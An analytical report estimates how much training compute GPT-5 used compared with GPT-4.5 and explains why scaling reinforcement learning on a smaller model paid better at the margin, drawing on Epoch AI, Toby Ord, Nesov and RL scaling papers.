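| Active parameters | Tokens | RL at 10% | RL at 100% | RL at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 30 trillion | 2.0e25 | 3.6e25 | 5.4e25 |
| 100 billion | 50 trillion | 3.3e25 | 6.0e25 | 9.0e25 |
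| 100 billion | 100 trillion | 6.6e25 | 1.2e26 | 1.8e26 |
| 200 billion | 50 trillion | 6.6e25 | 1.2e26 | 1.8e26 |
| 200 billion | 100 trillion | 1.3e26 | 2.4e26 | 3.6e26 |

GPT-5 reaches the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.3e26 FLOP, only in the bottom row of the table, which doubles both parameters and tokens. Even there, RL must have taken at least about as much compute as pretraining, a ratio in the upper part of the range. GPT-5 reaches the lower end of GPT-4.5's plausible range, about 1.3e26 FLOP, if either parameters or tokens are doubled and RL used twice as much compute as pretraining. Compared with the score-based estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 used more compute in two thirds of the table.

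RL alone could close the gap only if its compute were far outside the range. If pretraining used 3e25 FLOP, RL would have to use almost seven times as much, or 87% of the total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't have done this at the time because it lacked good training data and enough time and compute for experiments.

### More tokens than the size calls for

Price and speed indicate roughly how big a model is, but not how long it trained. Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about the hardware behind AI training, bases an objection on this. For any amount of training compute, some split between parameters and training tokens gives the best model. A developer can instead "overtrain" a smaller model on far more text, which wastes some of the training compute but makes every later answer cheaper. Developers have had a strong reason to do this since demand for AI products surged in 2023. Before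 then, according to Epoch AI, they chose model sizes that minimised the training compute needed for a given level of capability.

Nesov's example is gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, which OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. It is a mixture of experts with 116.8 billion parameters, of which only 5.1 billion are active for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the length of the training run as 2.1 million H100-hours, in a section headed "Pretraining". From this, the number of tokens follows in two steps:

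- An H100 can perform about 2e15 operations per second at 8-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 2.1 million hours come to about 6e24 FLOP.
- Dividing by 6 × 5.1 billion gives almost 200 trillion tokens. If OpenAI trained at 16-bit precision, which is half as fast, the answer is about 100 trillion.

DeepSeek pretrained the base of R1, which has seven times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-120b, on 15 trillion tokens. Nesov estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained on 80 to 180 times as many tokens as it would have been under the most efficient split of compute between model size and training tokens, and that a better-proportioned model could have matched it with a tenth to a fifth of the compute. OpenAI could easily spare the extra compute, since the whole run took about 1% of the chip-hours in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

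The same excess adds more compute when the model is larger. If GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters and was trained on 100 to 200 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 6e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP. If RL used the same amount again, the total is 1.2e26 to 2.4e26 FLOP, which is within the range for GPT-4.5. GPT-5's price would not reveal this, because the price depends on the model's size.

Nesov also considered a larger case, with 250 billion active parameters and ten times the efficient number of tokens, or roughly 300 trillion. Pretraining would then take 5e26 FLOP, or 175 million H100-hours, and he allowed the same number of hours for RL. The whole run would cost $700 million to $1 billion, more than GPT-4.5 likely cost. He called 300 trillion tokens unlikely, though he thought OpenAI could reach that number by repeating its data up to five times. He didn't offer the case as a best guess, but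 it shows that a model with a modest price could have taken this much compute to train.

The inference from gpt-oss is uncertain. OpenAI says only that the dataset has "trillions of tokens", which would be an odd description of 200 trillion. The 2.1 million hours may include RL, even though they are listed under pretraining. Many large runs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. If gpt-oss did this, the rule's factor would be about eight instead of six, and the estimated token count would be a quarter lower.

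The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gives another reason for doubt. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, 70% as many as the larger model. If both models had trained on the same amount of text with the same efficiency, the smaller one would have needed 70% as many hours. OpenAI reports that it needed almost ten times fewer hours than the larger model. Perhaps it trained on much less text, or perhaps the larger model, which has four times as many blocks of weights to choose from in each layer, left the chips waiting for data much more of the time. In the second case, the larger model's utilisation would be well below 40%, and it would have trained on fewer tokens than Nesov calculated.

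If half of the hours went to RL, and pretraining ran at 16-bit precision and 20% utilisation, the token count falls to about 25 trillion. That is still nearly 5,000 tokens per active parameter, against about 400 for DeepSeek's base model. OpenAI clearly overtrained a small model in 2025, but it is much less clear whether it had 100 trillion tokens to train GPT-5 on, and its researchers had said in April that data had become the limit on pretraining. On this evidence, GPT-5's total was probably below 1e26, though a higher total is a real possibility and a single number would be too precise.

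### Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP

Nesov's case gives pretraining and RL equal time on the chips. He estimates that pretraining would still use about four times as many FLOP, because generating the attempts in RL is slow.

The factor of four is a plausible guess. In the illustrative training step with 1,000 tasks, the update takes three quarters of the FLOP. If the update runs at 35% of the chips' peak speed, generation would have to run at about 3% of peak, and take up about 80% of the time, for the whole step to be four times less efficient than the update. Waiting for tools would lower the step's efficiency further.

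The claim that "RL took half of the compute" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which half. If the factor of four is right, Epoch AI's range converts as follows.

| RL compute relative to pretraining, in FLOP | RL share of FLOP | RL share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 29% |
| 45% | 31% | 64% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 200% | 67% | 89% |

At the geometric midpoint of the range, RL accounts for less than a third of the FLOP but almost two thirds of the chip time. OpenAI pays for chip time and has to divide it between projects, so the right-hand column better shows how much of its hardware RL used.

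Whether GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 can depend on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. At 16-bit precision and 35% utilisation, pretraining of 3e25 FLOP takes about 24 million H100-hours. RL with 200% of the pretraining FLOP, run at a quarter of the efficiency, takes another 190 million. The total is 214 million H100-hours, compared with 185 million in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 would have used only 9e25 FLOP against GPT-4.5's 2.3e26. With RL at 45%, GPT-5's total falls to about 66 million H100-hours, roughly a third of GPT-4.5's. So GPT-5 used less compute by either measure unless its RL was close to the top of the range.

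### A new base model or an old one

OpenAI has not revealed which base model GPT-5 uses. According to SemiAnalysis, the company made o1 by applying RL to an existing model, GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and then scaled up the same method for o3. Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice-president of research, described GPT-5 as roughly an o3.1 in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). If he meant its training as well as its behaviour, GPT-5 could be the result of further RL on o3's base model, which may also be GPT-4o's.

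Outsiders usually judge whether two models share a base model by comparing their knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data ends. AI Futures Project considers a reasoning model very unlikely to have a different cutoff from its base model. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023 and GPT-5's is about a year later, so by this test OpenAI pretrained a new base model for GPT-5.

GPT-4.1 weakens the test. Its knowledge cutoff is June 2024, eight months after GPT-4o's, yet an OpenAI developer said in a 2025 podcast that the full-sized GPT-4.1 was built on an older pretrained model, with changes only to the later stages of training. Those stages can include further training on recent text, which moves the cutoff without a new pretraining run. She didn't name the older model, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

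Experiments on subliminal learning suggest the same thing. In these, a model that has been given a preference for some animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists may pick up the same preference. The effect generally appears only when the two models started from the same weights, and it appeared in both directions between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The argument for a new base model is mostly that OpenAI had the opportunity to train one. It had plenty of compute and money in the fifteen months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Improvements to the architecture, such as ones that reduce the compute needed to process long conversations, would have justified a new pretraining run. Prices and scores close to GPT-4o's are only weak evidence against a new base model, since a company replacing a product may deliberately aim for the same size.

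OpenAI may also have had trouble with pretraining. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2026 that the company "has overcome their pre-training issues". An unsuccessful run would be a good reason to keep building on an old base model, but SemiAnalysis didn't say when the issues occurred or which models they affected.

GPT-4.5 is the least likely base for GPT-5. OpenAI sold GPT-5 at a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's price per input token, and GPT-5's training data covers events from months after GPT-4.5's pretraining probably began. GPT-4.5 may still have helped train GPT-5. AI Futures Project thinks that OpenAI has generally used its smartest models to produce training material for the models it was post-training. If so, some of GPT-4.5's compute contributed indirectly to GPT-5, and the estimates don't include it.

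Whether GPT-5 reused an older base model matters to Nesov's objection, because a heavily overtrained GPT-5 would almost certainly need a new pretraining run. If it did reuse one, its total compute includes the compute used to pretrain that base. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o used between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP (10th and 90th percentiles). If GPT-5 reused GPT-4o's base and RL added 10% to 200% of that compute, the total is between 1.1e25 and 1.5e26 FLOP, and only the very top of that range overlaps with the range for GPT-4.5.

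If GPT-5 reused an earlier base model, OpenAI would have done that model's pretraining in 2024, for a different product. Apart from any further pretraining on recent text, nearly all the new compute in GPT-5's final run would then be post-training, even if RL made up only a tenth of the total including the earlier pretraining.

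## Why reinforcement learning paid better at the margin

If GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI must have expected a better return from something other than a bigger pretraining run. According to Epoch AI, post-training typically received about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to use much more compute there productively. It argues that tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training compute also cost far less because the starting amount was so small, so the next dollar was better spent on post-training, especially reinforcement learning (RL).

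### The argument in dollars

Epoch AI's illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the post-training would add $4 million, or 2% of the cost of the run. Tripling the pretraining would add $400 million and roughly triple the cost of the run. If both steps improve the model equally, post-training achieves the improvement at one-hundredth of the cost.

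The argument would survive a much weaker premise. Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending adds a fixed amount to performance:

performance = a × log P + b × log R

Here P is spending on pretraining, R is spending on RL, and a and b measure how much each one helps. A small extra sum raises performance in proportion to a/P if spent on pretraining and b/R if spent on RL. Extra money is therefore better spent on RL as long as R/P is below b/a, and the best RL share of a fixed budget is b/(a + b). Under Epoch AI's premise, b is at least as large as a, so RL should receive at least half of the budget. But when RL spending starts at 1% of pretraining spending, extra money is better spent on RL even if b is only a fiftieth of a.

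Epoch AI separately uses the same figures to claim that, with the new techniques, $2 million of post-training can match the original performance with only $20 million of pretraining. This cuts the cost of the run by about 90%, from $202 million to $22 million. The comparison shows the benefit of switching to a better method while post-training spending stays constant, but not what a further $2 million would buy. OpenAI needed both the switch and further spending on post-training to be worthwhile.

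Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's pretraining compute is 3e25 FLOP, about an eighth of the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. If reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, that was enough to make up this difference, and GPT-5 would roughly have matched GPT-4.5 even without newer data and methods.

Epoch AI's figures for reasoning models whose developers published details suggest that RL started small. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the original base model. The equivalent share for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less than 0.01%. Both companies also trained their models on examples written by other reasoning models, so they may have needed less RL than OpenAI did.

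DeepSeek's R1 is a closer match for o1, but estimates of its RL compute disagree. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sibling of R1. If o1's RL used 20% as much compute as its pretraining, rather than 1%, then under Epoch AI's premise RL still produced more improvement per FLOP than pretraining, but by a factor of five instead of a hundred.

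### What reasoning training was worth

The figure of ten comes from an August 2025 Epoch AI study that measured the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. The study compared pairs of models in which one was probably the reasoning-trained version of the other, such as o1 and GPT-4o. As in its estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating test scores to compute, here using one family of models, such as the GPT series. It used the curve to find the pretraining compute that matched the reasoning model's score, then divided that by the non-reasoning model's training compute.

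On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times the pretraining compute to reach o1's score, whereas the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute actually used. Epoch AI made the same kind of estimate for two sets of competition mathematics problems and for Anthropic's Claude models. The multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. It also varied a lot between tests of the same model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning setting, it was four times as large on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond.

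The estimates depend on which base model each reasoning model is paired with. Epoch AI paired o3 with GPT-4o but thought o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1, and it assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The curves are also based on few models. They leave out improvements in pretraining methods, which probably makes the gains from reasoning training look too small. Later GPT models did better partly because OpenAI's methods had improved, but the curve is drawn as if compute explained all of the improvement. It therefore rises too steeply and underestimates how much extra pretraining compute would be needed to reach o1's score.

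Epoch AI then checked how widely reasoning helped across the benchmarks it tracks. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, including GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning training works best when a program can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, so the share of ordinary work that reasoning doesn't improve is probably higher than 10%.

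### GPT-4.5 against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's published scores allow a more direct comparison of the two strategies. The table gives three tests for which OpenAI reported scores for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 and o3 reasoned before answering and had no tools on GPQA.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-4.5's failures eliminated by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 38.0% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 60% |
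| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 50% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4% | 82.9% | 84.2% | 38% |

The gap is wide in programming, where GPT-4.5's extra pretraining had helped least, and wider in competition mathematics, where o3 solved 91.6% of the AIME 2024 problems and GPT-4.5 solved 36.7%. Most of the improvement in the table came with o3, four months before GPT-5, so OpenAI had seen that result when it decided to continue with RL.

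GPT-4.5 did better than the reasoning models on factual recall. It answered 62.5% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly without looking anything up, while o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model each answered only about half correctly. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, GPT-4.5 scored 78% and o3 scored 59%. One would expect this if a large pretrained model stores more facts and RL mainly teaches a model to use what it has. A model that can search the web can make up much of the difference, so weaker recall mattered less to OpenAI's customers than the gain in programming did.

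The evidence is less clear for creative work. GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing, but Epoch AI noted that o1, o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above it on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions.

### How much of the gain came from longer answers

The reasoning models used much more test-time compute than GPT-4.5 in these comparisons, so their scores don't isolate the effect of RL. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found that the training and the extra reasoning contributed about equally to the improvement.

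Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly between training and writing more tokens, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. In Epoch AI's dollar example, a developer that counted only the gain from training would need about $63 million of pretraining to match the original model, not $20 million. With the $2 million of post-training, the run would still cost about a third of the original $202 million. Even this split may credit training with too much, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with extended reasoning off. Turning it on multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20.

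Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took the objection much further in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He argues that RL's main contribution was to let models use long chains of thought productively, and that RL itself scales badly. His evidence is two charts OpenAI released with o1, which show AIME scores rising as compute grows about a hundredfold. The score rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

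The line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. If 100 times the test-time compute raises a score from 20% to 80%, RL compute would have to grow by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000, to do the same. Ord made a second measurement using a chart from the launch of o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

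Ord also compared o1 with o3, which OpenAI said it had trained with ten times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to RL compute, because OpenAI's chart includes an early version of o1 that scored about 25% on AIME with a thousandth of the final o1's compute. A model could hardly have scored that high with only a thousandth of o1's total training compute. Ord found that o3 could match o1 with about a third as many tokens, so a tenfold increase in RL improved performance about as much as a threefold increase in test-time compute. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL between o3 and GPT-5, although a better base model could produce the same saving.

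To compare RL with pretraining, Ord relied on two earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute gives the same improvement as about a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute to produce the same improvement, so six instead of three. It would therefore have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the traditional increase from one GPT generation to the next.

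This weakens the argument about GPT-5 much less than it seems to. In the formula above, Ord's figures make b a third of a, because RL needs six tenfold increases to achieve what pretraining does in two. When RL was 1% of pretraining, a dollar of RL still bought 33 times as much improvement as a dollar of pretraining. Ord calls the early scaling of RL a good deal because it began from a small base. His figures matter more for deciding when a developer should stop scaling RL. On Epoch AI's premise, RL should grow until it at least equals pretraining, while Ord's slope implies that RL should be only 25% of the two combined.

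Ord estimates that reasoning models needed about 30 times as many tokens to achieve most of their headline results, and the developer pays for those tokens with every use. But a bigger pretraining run also raises the cost of each use, because it usually produces a model that costs more per token. A short answer from GPT-4.5 could cost more than one from GPT-5 with thousands of tokens of reasoning.

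### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, and that extra test-time compute is often more efficient than extra RL for problems a model can already solve. But RL also lets models do tasks they could not do with any amount of test-time compute. Ord's exchange rate between RL and test-time compute can't capture this, since no number of extra tokens would make the weaker model match the stronger one.

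Epoch AI also expects long answers to become less of a burden. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took roughly 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend as a five- to tenfold reduction each year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to perform better on benchmarks than in use.

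The dispute over RL's slope is harder to settle. Epoch AI calls the data thin because the slopes come from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and the published version of the o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis. Ord cites a later version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range. But the points are still few, and both training curves measure only AIME math problems. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total, so the early curves may understate what a careful developer could achieve.

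Better algorithms could also raise the slope. Epoch AI notes that the RL recipe from Khatri and colleagues has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled its slope, b would rise to two-thirds of a, and the best RL share would rise from 25% to 40%. But the comparison with GRPO comes from much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

### What the RL scaling curves show

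Khatri, most of whose co-authors did the work at Meta, and his colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance depends on RL compute. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

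A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the second half. Developers can therefore forecast the return on a longer run, at least for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. The curve's shape also implies that the return eventually falls sharply. With B = 2, which is near the value for the best recipe tested, tripling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 90% of its possible gain, and tripling compute again takes the model only to 99%. Ord assumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve. If he is right, OpenAI's returns would also fall at some point.

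Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one experiment by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Allowing longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger base model helped far more than either change. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models also did better in mathematics at equal RL compute, across sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

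In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) show one way extra compute stops helping. They varied how many attempts a model makes at each problem before each update. With more compute, the best number of attempts rose, then levelled off. In their main experiment, 512 attempts did as well as any number up to 2,048. They expected this because the base model and the problems stayed the same, much as enlarging a network eventually stops helping without more training data.

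In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) divided a single compute budget between pretraining and RL, which none of these experiments did. They pretrained small chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. For four of the model sizes, they compared different ways of dividing the same total compute. At small budgets, spending almost everything on pretraining gave the best results, because RL could do little with a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL increased, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

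This supports the direction of Epoch AI's argument, since a developer with a strong base model and only 1% of its compute in RL was probably spending too little on RL. It also shows that pretraining and RL reinforce each other, which the simple formula with a and b leaves out. The chess models improved faster under RL when they had seen more pretraining data, and so did a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. However, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. When a model had 16 tries, extra pretraining often helped more than extra RL. The chess models also had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, so their results can't establish the best share of compute to spend on RL for GPT-5.

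The return on RL also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one got better where the other got worse. In samples of equal size, Qwen used an average of 3.24 solution methods per question before training and 2.66 after, though about 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. They conclude that RL largely changes which methods a model prefers, and that this helps when a new task calls for those methods and hurts when it doesn't. A developer that wants broad improvement therefore has to apply RL to many kinds of task, and a compute-equivalent gain measured in mathematics doesn't carry over to the others.

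### Why the advantage expires

RL initially took little extra compute to scale because so little was being used, but scaling it removed that advantage. Epoch AI cites a growth rate of tenfold every four months, which matches the interval between o1 and o3. The table starts RL at 1% of pretraining compute, applies that growth rate while holding pretraining constant, and shows how much each option would add to the run's total compute.

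| Months | RL relative to pretraining | Added by tripling RL | Added by tripling pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 198% |
| 4 | 10% | 18% | 182% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 1,000% | 182% | 18% |

After eight months, RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and tripling it doubles the compute of the whole run. Ord makes the same point with tenfold increases. If RL grows from 1% of pretraining to 10%, the run uses only 9% more compute. A tenfold increase from parity makes the run use 5.5 times as much. In November 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but not quite there, although a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached it in July.

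Eight months may be an overestimate. If o1's RL already used 20% as much compute as its pretraining, as DeepSeek-R1's did, growth at the same rate would bring the two level in under three months. RL also catches up sooner when compute is measured in chip-hours. Nesov estimates that RL takes four times as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining. If so, RL would use as much chip time as pretraining once it reached 25% of pretraining's FLOP, which would take less than six months starting from 1%. The growth rate is uncertain because it depends heavily on a single jump between two models.

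Once RL takes up a large part of a training run, its compute can't keep growing much faster than the run as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months instead of four. Epoch expected this slowdown within about a year of its 2025 analysis, and possibly sooner if developers ran short of suitable training problems.

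GPT-5 was probably near the point where RL stopped being the better use of additional compute. At the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, its RL used about 45% as much FLOP as its pretraining. If RL helps at least as much as pretraining, as Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI still had reason to more than double RL before spending more on pretraining, but Ord's slope implies that the next dollar should already have gone to pretraining.

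## Why the reinforcement learning went into a smaller model

Better returns explain why OpenAI put more compute into RL, but not why it trained a smaller model than GPT-4.5 with it. OpenAI had probably finished pretraining GPT-4.5 by September 2024, when it released the preview of o1. It therefore had a very large base model, a new way of training it, and eleven months to combine the two before GPT-5 came out. The experiments on open models and on chess suggest that RL achieves more on a stronger base, which makes the choice of a smaller model even odder.

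Outsiders have offered several explanations: deadlines, the cost of experiments, a shortage of training tasks, the cost of running a large model, and trouble with pretraining itself. More than one was probably true, but they are worth separating because they imply different things about the models that came after GPT-5.

### Deadlines

Market pressure is a large part of Epoch AI's explanation. Anthropic's models had consistently beaten OpenAI's at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Palazzolo writes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks* that OpenAI had also been under pressure to show major gains since November 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported diminishing returns from its pretraining. Altman said around then that OpenAI was "prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors". According to The Information, he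 added that limited computing made it hard to launch too many things in parallel.

This explains why OpenAI didn't start a pretraining run much larger than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP, the size that the old naming pattern required, would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You thought that would be "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and for serving customers. A scaled-up model would also have taken another year, whereas OpenAI could have a better reasoning model by the summer.

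Deadlines are a much weaker explanation for passing over GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already pretrained it. Using a smaller model wasn't quick or smooth either. OpenAI published impressive test results for o3 in December 2024, but when its researchers turned the model into a version that could chat with customers, the gains "largely vanished", two people involved told The Information. A shortage of time would explain the choice of a smaller model only if RL takes much longer on a large model than on a small one.

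### What RL costs on a large model

Reinforcement learning probably takes much longer than pretraining for the same amount of compute. At the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, GPT-5's RL used about 1.35e25 FLOP. If it ran at a quarter of pretraining's efficiency, it would have taken 43 million H100-hours, or 18 days on 100,000 chips.

GPT-4.5's size is unknown, but using ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute on only twice the text implies about 1.4 trillion active parameters, fourteen times the estimate for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on as many tokens as GPT-5's used would therefore take fourteen times the compute, or about 600 million H100-hours. That is 250 days on 100,000 H100s and would cost $1.2 billion at $2 per H100-hour. GPT-4.5's entire pretraining run took about 185 million H100-hours in the middle estimate.

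Epoch AI's argument is about the trials needed before the final run to find out which tasks, graders and settings work. The answers can change with the model. On the figures above, a trial one tenth as long as the final run costs about $9 million on the smaller model and $120 million on the larger, so one trial on the larger model costs as much as about fourteen on the smaller.

Extra chips also do little to shorten a single attempt, because the model writes it one token at a time. Suppose the smaller model writes 50 tokens a second and the larger one 15. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then takes the smaller model a little over three minutes and the larger one eleven. If the developer waits for each batch of attempts before updating the weights, 5,000 updates take at least 12 days with the smaller model and 39 with the larger. Developers can overlap generation with updating, but the model then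 learns from attempts written by a slightly outdated version.

There are two good replies to this. First, a larger model may need fewer attempts. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Second, OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 less RL than GPT-5 received. If o1's RL took 1% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, the same number of tokens on GPT-4.5 would have taken roughly 17 million H100-hours, less than a tenth of its pretraining. At 20%, the higher of the estimates for DeepSeek-R1, it would have taken about 340 million, and the RL would no longer have been a small addition.

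The cost of RL explains why OpenAI didn't train GPT-4.5 with RL at full scale. But it doesn't clearly rule out a reasoning version with about as much RL as o1. OpenAI may have built one and not released it, or may have decided it would be too expensive to sell.

### Too few tasks

Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI lacked the tasks and graders to scale RL much further, even on the smaller model. This shortage would help explain why GPT-5 used less total compute than GPT-4.5, but it is a weaker explanation for the choice of a smaller base model, because a task written for a small model can also train a large one.

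Easy tasks do stop being useful sooner when the base model is stronger. With eight attempts at a problem and two successes, the update weights described earlier add up to 3 (two attempts at 0.75 and six at 0.25). With seven successes they add up to 1.75, and with eight they add up to zero. A set of problems that improved o1 a lot might therefore improve a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 only a little. But some problems that a small model never solves would become useful because the larger model could sometimes solve them, so the net effect on the supply of useful tasks could go either way.

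A shortage of RL tasks favors more pretraining, which needs no graders and improves a model across domains at once. tmychow points out that a company whose customers do many kinds of work has to apply RL in many domains, partly because training in one can damage another. For example, models tuned to chat play chess worse than similar models that are closer to their pretrained state. If OpenAI was short of tasks and still held back from pretraining, something else must have made a larger model unattractive.

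### Memory and the price of a long answer

One possible reason is the hardware that runs the finished model. A chip can use weights quickly only if they are in the fast memory beside it. That memory also has to hold a cache for each conversation in progress, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reread everything before each new token. The cache grows with every token, so long chains of thought need a lot of room.

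If GPT-4.5's 1.4 trillion active parameters were a fifth of its total, it would have 7 trillion parameters, which would occupy 7 terabytes (TB) at one byte each. The table compares the Nvidia systems that OpenAI could have run it on.

| System | Fast memory | Units needed for 7 TB of weights | Left for caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 11 | 0.04 TB |
| Server with eight B200s | 1.44 TB | 5 | 0.2 TB |
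| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 13.7 TB | 1 | 6.7 TB |

Such a model has to be split across several eight-GPU servers, and the links between servers are slower than those inside each one. An operator also needs several more servers than the minimum to make room for caches. With little cache space, each group of servers can serve only a few conversations at a time, so the cost of all the chips is shared by only a few customers. In the NVL72, fast links connect all 72 chips, so the whole model fits in one unit with almost half the memory free. A model with 500 billion parameters, 100 billion of them active, takes up 0.5 TB and fits in a single H100 server.

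NVL72 racks began to arrive in large numbers only around late April 2025. METR's evaluators had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its August release, so OpenAI had largely finished it by early July. OpenAI would therefore have had about ten weeks to train a reasoning model of GPT-4.5's size on the racks, and it would have needed many racks to serve that model.

List prices give an idea of what customers would have paid. A hard mathematics problem with a 1,000-token question and 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs $3.08 at GPT-4.5's price and 20 cents at GPT-5's. A $20 monthly subscription would cover six such questions at GPT-4.5's price and about a hundred at GPT-5's. The difference is larger when the model reads a lot. A programming job in which it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $18 at GPT-4.5's price and 45 cents at GPT-5's.

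GPT-4.5's price is a poor guide to what the model would cost to run on better hardware. Reading a million tokens with 1.4 trillion active parameters takes 2.8e18 FLOP, or 39 minutes on one H100 at 8-bit precision and 60% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour that is about $1.30, and OpenAI charged $75. Writing tokens puts more load on memory and costs more than reading them, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that servers short of memory, scarce chips or a deliberately high margin set the price.

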